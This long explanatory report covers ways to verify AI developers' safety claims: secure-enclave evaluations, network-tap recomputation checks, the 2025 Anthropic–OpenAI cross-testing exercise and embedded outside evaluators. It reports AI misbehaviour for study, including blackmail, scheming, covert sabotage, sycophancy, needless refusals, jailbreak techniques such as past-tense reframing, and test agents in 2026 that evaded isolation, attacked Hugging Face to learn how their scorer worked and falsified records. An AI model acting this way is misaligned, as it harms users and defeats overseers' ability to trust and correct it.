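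In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a solution with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic played the owner of a secret model and the institute played the owner of secret questions, but neither used a real secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions.

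Each organisation kept its material on its own server, next to a fake version with the same format. A researcher used the fake versions to write the test code. Staff from both organisations read and approved the code. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud then received the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and participants spent the other 96 per cent or so of the time writing, checking and approving the test. Computing would take up a larger share with a large model, but lawyers and security staff might also need more time. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website. The pilot left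 the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which a company would want to avoid. Larger systems might also leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

This pilot was a rehearsal with public data, but Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes it as a test on private data and uses it as evidence that verification which protects secrets is already possible. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed its central goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

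Tests with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights and without showing Google their questions. AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that the industry consortium MLCommons had never given to any model. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about content harmful in Singapore.

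The technical report gives no scores, so the test is evidence about the method, not about the model's safety. Trask and colleagues disclose three gaps in the method in *Double Blind Evals*. Google's code for running the model relied on private components that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI knew about the private code and accepted the arrangement.

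Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in verifying the enclave. Other companies made the chips, which gave AVERI some independent protection, but at several points it had to trust the company it was testing. That is reasonable in a first trial between willing partners, but a rival of Google would probably want someone else to run the enclave. The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many processors that communicate constantly.

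Even with these gaps, the method suits an exchange without binding limits because it lets a developer accept a demanding test without revealing its weights. This also makes secrecy a weaker excuse for refusing such a test.

### Checking what a data centre computes

A developer might also want to prove how it uses its computers, for example that a group of chips was used last month only to answer customers' requests and not to train a new model. Engineers are working on a three-step check in which the developer declares its work, a device records the traffic between its computers, and the verifier has a random sample of the work rerun.

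In the declaration, the prover lists the programs it ran, the data they used and the chips they ran on. The recording comes from network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. A tap can be as simple as a piece of glass that splits the light in an optical fibre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that engineers can add taps to existing data centres, on connections to the outside world or between the machines inside.

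A full copy of the traffic would reveal the developer's secrets, so the recorder stores only hashes. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that develops verification hardware, describes the result as a record of what data has crossed a link. The developer keeps the data and the verifier keeps the hashes, which work as commitments that the developer did not choose. If the developer later claims that a job used different data, the hashes won't match.

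The verifier then picks some jobs at random. The developer supplies their original data, and a computer checks it against the recorded hashes and runs the declared program again. This happens in a facility with no outside connection, so the verifier never takes the data away. If the developer was honest, the new output should match the old one. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. Fast, complicated chips redo the work, while very simple devices that each side can check for itself do the hashing and control what information gets out.

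The outputs may differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because AI chips round off numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The comparison has to allow for these small differences without letting a dishonest developer hide the use of a different model. Researchers have developed methods for this, including DiFR, which Amodo is using in a pilot.

Amodo distinguishes correctness, meaning that each recorded job was what the developer said it was, from completeness, meaning that the record includes every job that ran. Recomputing a sample of jobs tests correctness. Completeness is harder to test, because data might leave by a route with no tap, or a chip might work on something already in its memory. Amodo is therefore also working on ways to wipe a chip's memory and to measure its power use, which roughly indicates how much it is computing.

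*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. Even if the taps worked perfectly, others would still have to decide whether the declared work is acceptable, and the method is not designed to find computers that the developer never declared.

### How many jobs to check

Suppose a fraction f of the recorded jobs are not what the developer says they are. A single random check misses them with probability 1 − f. The chance that k independent checks all miss them is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is:

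P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If the developer has misdeclared 1 per cent of the jobs and the verifier checks 300, then P = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed for this level of confidence rises quickly as the cheating gets rarer:

| Share of jobs misdeclared | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

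About 300 checks are enough whether the data centre ran a million jobs or a billion, so sampling is a small burden for large operators. It works best against large-scale cheating, such as secretly using a tenth of the chips to train a model, and is nearly useless against a single event. If one job out of a million copied the model's weights to an outsider, 300 checks would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

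The formula also holds only if the verifier samples from everything that ran. Suppose a data centre runs a million recorded jobs and another 10,000 that go unrecorded because their machines have no tap. The hidden jobs are about 1 per cent of the total, but f is zero among the recorded jobs, so the verifier will find nothing after 300 checks or 300,000. Fitting the missing tap would help far more than increasing the sample.

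The developer must not be able to predict which jobs will be sampled, or it could behave honestly on just those jobs. The two sides can prevent this by waiting until the recorder has stored the hashes, then choosing the jobs with a random number they generate together.

Checks can also be wrong. If recomputation detects only half of the misdeclared jobs it examines, the chance of finding one with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If it also raises a false alarm for one honest job in a thousand, an honest developer would face a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in each round of 300 checks. Rivals may treat a false alarm as proof of cheating, as some American officials did with uncertain estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. Developers should therefore agree in advance on how to recheck a suspicious result before anyone makes an accusation.

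### The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter, known as "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter shows demand for verification within the industry, but it doesn't commit any company to using the tools.

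Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It says such systems might check, for example, that certain chips only run models and never train them, that the model running on them has passed particular safety tests, or that a training project follows an agreed program and set of data. Amodo has also compared ways of hashing network traffic. Its description of the pilot covers the plan and equipment but gives no results.

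Lucid Computing, a start-up, is working on a test that should reveal more, because it will pay experts to try to break the system. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with 16 NVIDIA H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that uses its computers for real work. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The processors provide attestation of the model, other devices measure power use and network traffic, and a separate computer compares all of this with a signed list of the jobs the institute declared.

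The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. The two organisations have promised to agree on rules for publication before testing begins, and to publish failures as well as successes. These precautions are sensible because a company that tests its own product has reasons to choose easy attacks and keep quiet about bad results. Lucid wants to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent of known values. It also wants to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed level, and to fix every serious flaw the attackers find.

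As of August 2026, Lucid had published this plan but no results. It expects the project to take 18 months and says the system will not be good enough to verify a treaty. Nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and the hardest part would be installing that many devices and making sure nobody had tampered with them. The system can't detect work on computers outside it, and it can reduce accidental information leaks but not eliminate them.

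Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the basic algorithms for recomputing work had advanced well but that most of what would turn them into a usable system had not. The review rated tap installation, physical security and the security of the recomputation servers as behind schedule, and found that nobody had begun testing recomputation systems by attacking them. Both firms would benefit from more spending on verification, which gives them a reason to stress the unfinished work. Their assessment still deserves weight because it is less flattering to their field than it could have been.

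### What is feasible now

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to start using. His 2026 article builds on *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report on which he was lead author. He argues that companies and government institutes could already use enclaves to give evaluators much deeper access to commercial models. For example, a developer might let an agreed program search its training data for dangerous material and report only whether it found any. Customers could also confirm which model was answering them. Harack thinks the 2024 pilot's approach could be used at scale today.

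Harack is more cautious about state secrets. Confidential computing was not designed to resist a great power, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to assume that it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has similar doubts. Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The prover would do its work on its own computers, which would produce commitments that the verifier could rely on. The prover would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where a program would check it against the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules. Both sides could read that program in full beforehand, whereas nobody can check what a human inspector will remember. Harack expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

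The optimists and the sceptics disagree less than they first appear to, because Harack's claim about present use concerns commercial secrets, while Lucid's warning concerns treaties and huge data centres. Still, the evidence does not fully support the claim that companies could work at scale today. The 2024 pilot protected nothing secret, and the Google test involved one small model and some code that the evaluators couldn't inspect. Secret tests of individual models are feasible now if the parties place some trust in the company running the enclave, but checks on everything a large data centre does remain unproven.

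Some claims are also harder to verify than others, however good the equipment. A developer can show that it ran a safety test by producing one reliable record, but to show that it has not trained a secret model, it would need evidence about every computer it could have used. The Oxford report lists this imbalance as one of the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. A treaty that bans an activity depends on verifying that the activity has not happened, so it would need taps on every declared cluster and a way to look for undeclared ones, perhaps with the help of whistleblowers or intelligence agencies.

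Developers in an exchange without binding limits can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing claims they can prove, but this also lets them avoid the claims their rivals care about most. For example, a company could prove that the model it sells passed a test while revealing nothing about a more powerful model it uses internally.

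## Testing one another's models

In cross-testing, a competitor designs the tests, so the developer has less freedom to prove only the claims that suit it. The 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI, which OpenAI called the first major one of its kind, is the best evidence of how much a rival can learn about a model from outside the company that built it.

### How the 2025 exercise worked

Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July 2025 on four OpenAI models that customers were using: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can switch this feature on or off in the two Claude models.

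Both companies worked through public APIs, so neither saw the other's weights or training data. They relaxed filters outside the models, but the safeguards trained into the models stayed in place. Anthropic did not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing software could not easily run the model.

The companies have since replaced all six models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, before either company had published its results. The scores therefore can't be used to judge current products, and the exercise is now mainly useful as a trial of the method.

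### What Anthropic found

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The auditor started from 250 short instructions, then invented situations, played the user and supplied fake files and tools. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging, and Anthropic's researchers reviewed some of them by hand.

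GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged it, they helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make bombs and drugs, and shop for nuclear material on criminal websites. A simple request was usually enough. In a less dramatic case, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 to rearrange the savings of a 68-year-old widow worried about risk. It proposed a portfolio of volatile investments that would raise the firm's annual fees from about 1 to about 3 per cent of her money. Claude Opus 4 sometimes helped with similar requests but resisted more, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious still.

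Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model encouraged the beliefs of a user who appeared to be delusional. It typically first suggested that the user seek help, then started encouraging the beliefs after a few more messages. This behavior was most common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, but even o3 supported a simulated cancer patient's increasingly wild belief that her doctor was poisoning her.

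Anthropic also counted needless refusals. In these extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4 per cent of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1 per cent.

Another set of tests gave models a reason to act against the people they worked for. In a scenario set in a fictional company, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to adapt the scenario for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those of other models. GPT-4.1 behaved about as badly overall as Anthropic's Sonnet models.

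Anthropic also measured whether models could secretly carry out a harmful task while doing an ordinary one under supervision. Its own models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model could use Anthropic's software. They found no model from either company egregiously misaligned, meaning that none showed a strong general tendency to work against people.

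### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested whether models followed the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, the hidden instructions contained a password and users tried to trick the model into revealing it. The two Claude models and o3 all had perfect scores. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4 recognised one trick and decided not to reveal the password, but then printed it while explaining that decision. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user repeatedly pushed the model to break an instruction.

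The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting rules. Putting a question in the past tense worked surprisingly well on the Claude models. They declined to explain how to promote racism but described how people had promoted it in the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted this better, though it sometimes answered requests written in code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the easiest to jailbreak.

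In a second jailbreak test, models were instructed to act as a mathematics tutor who never gives away the answer. The most successful attack, which worked on all but one model, was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson. Claude Sonnet 4 did far better with reasoning switched off than Claude Opus 4 did with it on, so reasoning does not always make a model safer.

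The companies' models differed most in how they handled uncertainty. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models nearly always tried and made many more mistakes. On a set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

Suppose this ratio is one to one. Out of 100 questions, a cautious model answers 30 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. A bolder one answers 96 and gets 48 right and 48 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two, the cautious model scores −15 and the bolder one −48. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, they score 7.5 and 24. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is different for a doctor and for someone playing a quiz.

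OpenAI tested for scheming, meaning deliberate deception in pursuit of a goal, by running 13 scenarios 100 times each. It designed them with Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models. In one, a model received an impossible programming task and could pretend to have finished it. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that average scheming rates were below 25 per cent for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly.

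OpenAI also read the models' reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, the plan was usually explicit in its reasoning text, which would make the lie easier for a monitor to catch. Claude Opus 4 often deceived without using any words associated with deception.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Each company warned readers against using its results to rank the models, partly because it had built many of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. OpenAI's testers had found the prompts for the instruction-conflict test by attacking particular OpenAI models, and then used the same prompts on the other models. Suppose two models each fail on 10 per cent of all possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the prompts that defeat the first model, it will fail on all of them and the second will fail on about 10 per cent, although both are equally safe.

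Developing test scenarios against the tester's own models should make those models look worse. OpenAI had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Perhaps the scenarios work equally well on any company's models, or perhaps the Claude models would have looked worse on a neutral set of scenarios.

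Unfamiliar software has the opposite effect. Anthropic's auditor made models write tool commands as ordinary text, although OpenAI's models normally use a dedicated channel. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations, most often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. Some of the apparent caution in OpenAI's models may therefore have been failure to use the tools correctly. In the tutoring test, OpenAI left out a type of message that gives developers' instructions more weight, because Claude has no equivalent. With that message included, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1, which had done poorly, scored above 0.75.

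Even results for the same Claude model aren't comparable between the two reports, because Anthropic's auditor tested it with reasoning off, whereas OpenAI usually tested it with reasoning on.

Automated graders also made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which told the landlord to judge every applicant on income, references and rental history, as the law requires. When OpenAI's researchers checked a large sample by hand, they found such mistakes for every model, but more for Claude. They concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test.

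The scoring method made these errors matter more. OpenAI's main measure counted only the tenth of attempts that the grader rated most harmful. With 60 questions and 20 disguises, that is about 120 of 1,200 attempts. If the grader wrongly rated 60 safe answers as very harmful, it would be wrong about only 5 per cent of all attempts but could be wrong about half of those that counted.

The choice of technique could also change the ranking. Anthropic ran a second auditor 50 times on each model, letting it try many short attacks instead of long conversations. In the first auditor's tests, o3 had appeared safer than Claude Opus 4 on misuse, but in the second's it showed no advantage over either Claude model.

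Limited access left other questions open. A tester without the weights can't examine what happens inside a model, and one without the training data can't tell whether the developer trained the model on similar tests. Access was also uneven, since OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning but Anthropic couldn't see the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

These problems affect comparisons between models more than the discovery of faults. If GPT-4.1 helps a simulated terrorist, a reader can judge the transcript without knowing how often Claude would have done the same. Bowman and colleagues treat their blackmail tests as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how common it is. Cross-testing is therefore better suited to finding problems for a developer to investigate than to informing the public about which company is safer.

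### Whether either company changed anything

Both companies described improvements in newer models. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was substantially better at avoiding sycophancy, false answers and misuse, and credited part of this to a new training method. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. Anthropic had also changed Claude's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy.

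It is much harder to show that the exercise caused any of this. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and it released GPT-5 only about a month after the tests ended. Anthropic used its own tests to measure Opus 4.1's progress. Neither company let the other rerun its tests on the newer models and publish the results, which would have been the simplest way to show improvement.

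The clearest reported benefit was to the tests. Bowman and colleagues said working on unfamiliar models exposed many ways to improve Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic also released some of its test materials for others to use. It expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety work because they take so much organising. It thought publishing tests would reach more developers. Published tests take less work to share, but a developer can train its models to pass them.

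### The contract discussed in 2026

The contract that the two companies discussed in 2026 would have formalized such tests, with API access to each other's commercial models and a ban on keeping data. Press accounts disagreed about whether the talks were still under way. The Information, which broke the story on 21 September, reported in its headline only that the companies "neared" a deal, and its article places the idea in the recent past, before the year's series of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology.

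Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, goes further, stating that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan, who writes for investors, relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting. Still, none of these accounts mentions a signature, and they fit stalled or abandoned talks better than a completed agreement.

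Even a signed contract would have covered only access and data, so neither company would have had to fix or withdraw a model that failed the other's tests. The deal also excluded unreleased models, so every test would have come after the decision to release.

The ban on keeping data could also have weakened the tests. In 2025 both companies supported their findings with long extracts from conversations. Researchers need such records to check for grading mistakes or repeat a test later. The press accounts don't explain whether "data" included the models' answers. A workable contract would have to let testers keep enough evidence to defend their findings.

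On 14 September, Elon Musk suggested that his company xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let competitors test their models before release. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he compared this to having rivals mark your homework and acknowledged that the other companies had not accepted. Under his plan, rivals could raise the alarm in time for a developer to delay a release, but they could not veto it.

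A warning might still have legal consequences. Musk argued that if a rival raised a serious concern about a model, and the company released it anyway and it caused harm, the company would face enormous liability. The warning would be written evidence that the company knew of the danger. This could make developers take test results more seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to refuse the test. Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing is unstable because a company that takes part creates a record that its competitors avoid by staying out. The 2025 exercise shows that companies will sometimes accept this risk, at least for models they have already released.

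### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, used a different design for its first joint exercise, announced in November 2024. Experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led tests of a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to invent information when answering from a supplied text.

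In a second exercise, the institutes tested two models in ten languages. They found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and that automated graders still needed human checks. The network published a third exercise in July 2025, on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cyberattacks. Because methods for testing agents were still immature, the institutes concentrated on problems with the tests and did not try to rank the models.

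When several institutes run the same test on the same model, any disagreement between their scores must come from how they ran it or from chance. In their exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, software and graders, so nobody could separate the effects of these differences. OpenAI concluded that standard testing software would make future exercises easier, and said the American and British institutes were well placed to help.

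The institutes had an easier political task, though. They don't sell competing models, and Meta had already let anyone download Llama's weights. China was not among the network's founding members, so these exercises show how partners can agree on a measurement but offer little evidence about whether rivals would accept one.

### What a rival can gain from a test

The main commercial worry is distillation, or training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one by using its answers. Cross-testing produces many such answers. For its misuse scores, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each from the tested model, and 250 longer ones with about 40 replies each. These figures appear to be per model, which would make roughly 26,000 replies from each.

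This worry is weaker for models already on sale, because a competitor can obtain answers from them without a testing agreement. Most answers in a safety test also come from strange or hostile situations, so they are probably poor training data for a general product. The risk is greater with unreleased models, whose answers are not available elsewhere. The reported 2026 terms addressed this risk by excluding unreleased models and forbidding the companies to keep data. The ban on keeping data is hard to enforce because the tester handles the answers on its own computers.

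A tester also learns where a competitor's model fails. Ehsan points out that testing reveals the model's abilities and safeguards, which the competitor would normally protect as a trade secret. Publishing the results helps other developers fix similar faults but can also help attackers. OpenAI published the exact wording of several prompts that had defeated most of the models in its tutoring test, which did little harm because the protected information was the answer to a mathematics problem. Anthropic removed the details from conversations about biological weapons and drugs. A competitor's sales staff could also use the results, for example to tell customers that Claude refuses too many questions.

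These drawbacks fall on the company that opens its model, while everyone benefits from safer AI. Developers could reduce them by giving each other time to repair a fault before publication and by describing dangerous methods only in general terms, but a rival would still know about the fault first.

Independent assessors can get much deeper access. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations see unfinished versions of its models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Yet developers worry that even these assessors might carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one proposed safeguard would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Such a rule could not make it safe to admit a competitor, because its staff would go back to building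 a rival model as soon as the test ended.

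## Outside evaluators inside the company

A company can show an independent evaluator secrets that it would keep from a competitor, because the evaluator doesn't sell a rival model. The evaluator then publishes a conclusion that rivals, customers and governments can use without seeing the secrets. Embedded evaluators can examine how the company trains and supervises its models, as well as how the models answer questions.

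In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company compares this to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, however, AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate over what those evaluators see.

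The value of an evaluator's conclusion therefore depends on the terms of the evaluation: who chose the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator could see, what it must keep secret, who controls the report, and who has to respond to it. OpenAI tried an early version of such terms in summer 2026 with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### The Hugging Face investigation

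In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

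OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from a shared store, and some discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

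The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale.

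Testers with only an API could not have discovered this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI supplied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, but not all at once. The investigators planned one visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. When they then asked how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for 5 and 6 August. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them again for 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but a team that stopped after the first would have drawn its conclusions from incomplete records.

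The three investigators had about 18 working days on site between them. To read 1,300 transcripts, each would have had to read about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

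The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent another attack. On 28 July, the day before its staff arrived, METR had published its views on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wanted, which included running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents. Without evidence from training, the investigators could describe in detail what the agents did but could say much less about how OpenAI came to produce agents that behaved this way.

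OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were allowed to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

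METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company's goodwill for its next investigation. The investigators knew that companies might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents if doing so caused them too many problems. They acknowledged that this concern affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

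### The pledges of September 2026

AI companies had used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the testers' job as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them. After the Hugging Face attack, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators see far more.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match the commitment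 and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. CNBC (2026) reported that Faculty's staff would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. When Anthropic announced the choice, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

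On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes the three levels into which Anthropic had by then sorted its evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was then the only evaluator at the highest level.

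OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research had helped design the scheming tests in the 2025 exercise. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and Transluce is a nonprofit that researches how to evaluate them.

### What each evaluator may see

OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Apollo Research described its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table also includes Anthropic's terms and details from ITPro and Mother Jones. Reinforcement learning, which appears in METR's entry, is a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

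| Evaluator | What it may see | What it is to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Two public reports, from six people working on site for four months |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, described only as "deep access" | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some of them published |
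| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with records of how they behaved | An assessment of misaligned behaviour in that run; a second one, of OpenAI's monitoring, is agreed in outline |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | A review of what OpenAI's alignment tests miss and how to improve them |
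| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Its own public assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the choice | Tests of safeguards and of how models behave |

Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during use inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they tried. All four are precise enough that evidence could refute them. The third is the hardest to support, since Apollo will see only part of that use.

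The agreements offer less than Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

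Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. The published terms support this conclusion. They also allow useful work, particularly by METR, which can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the one training run it examines.

### The right to publish

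While these arrangements were taking shape, the companies and their evaluators argued over who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control because they feared published findings would reveal trade secrets. One of them said the companies had also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

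Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

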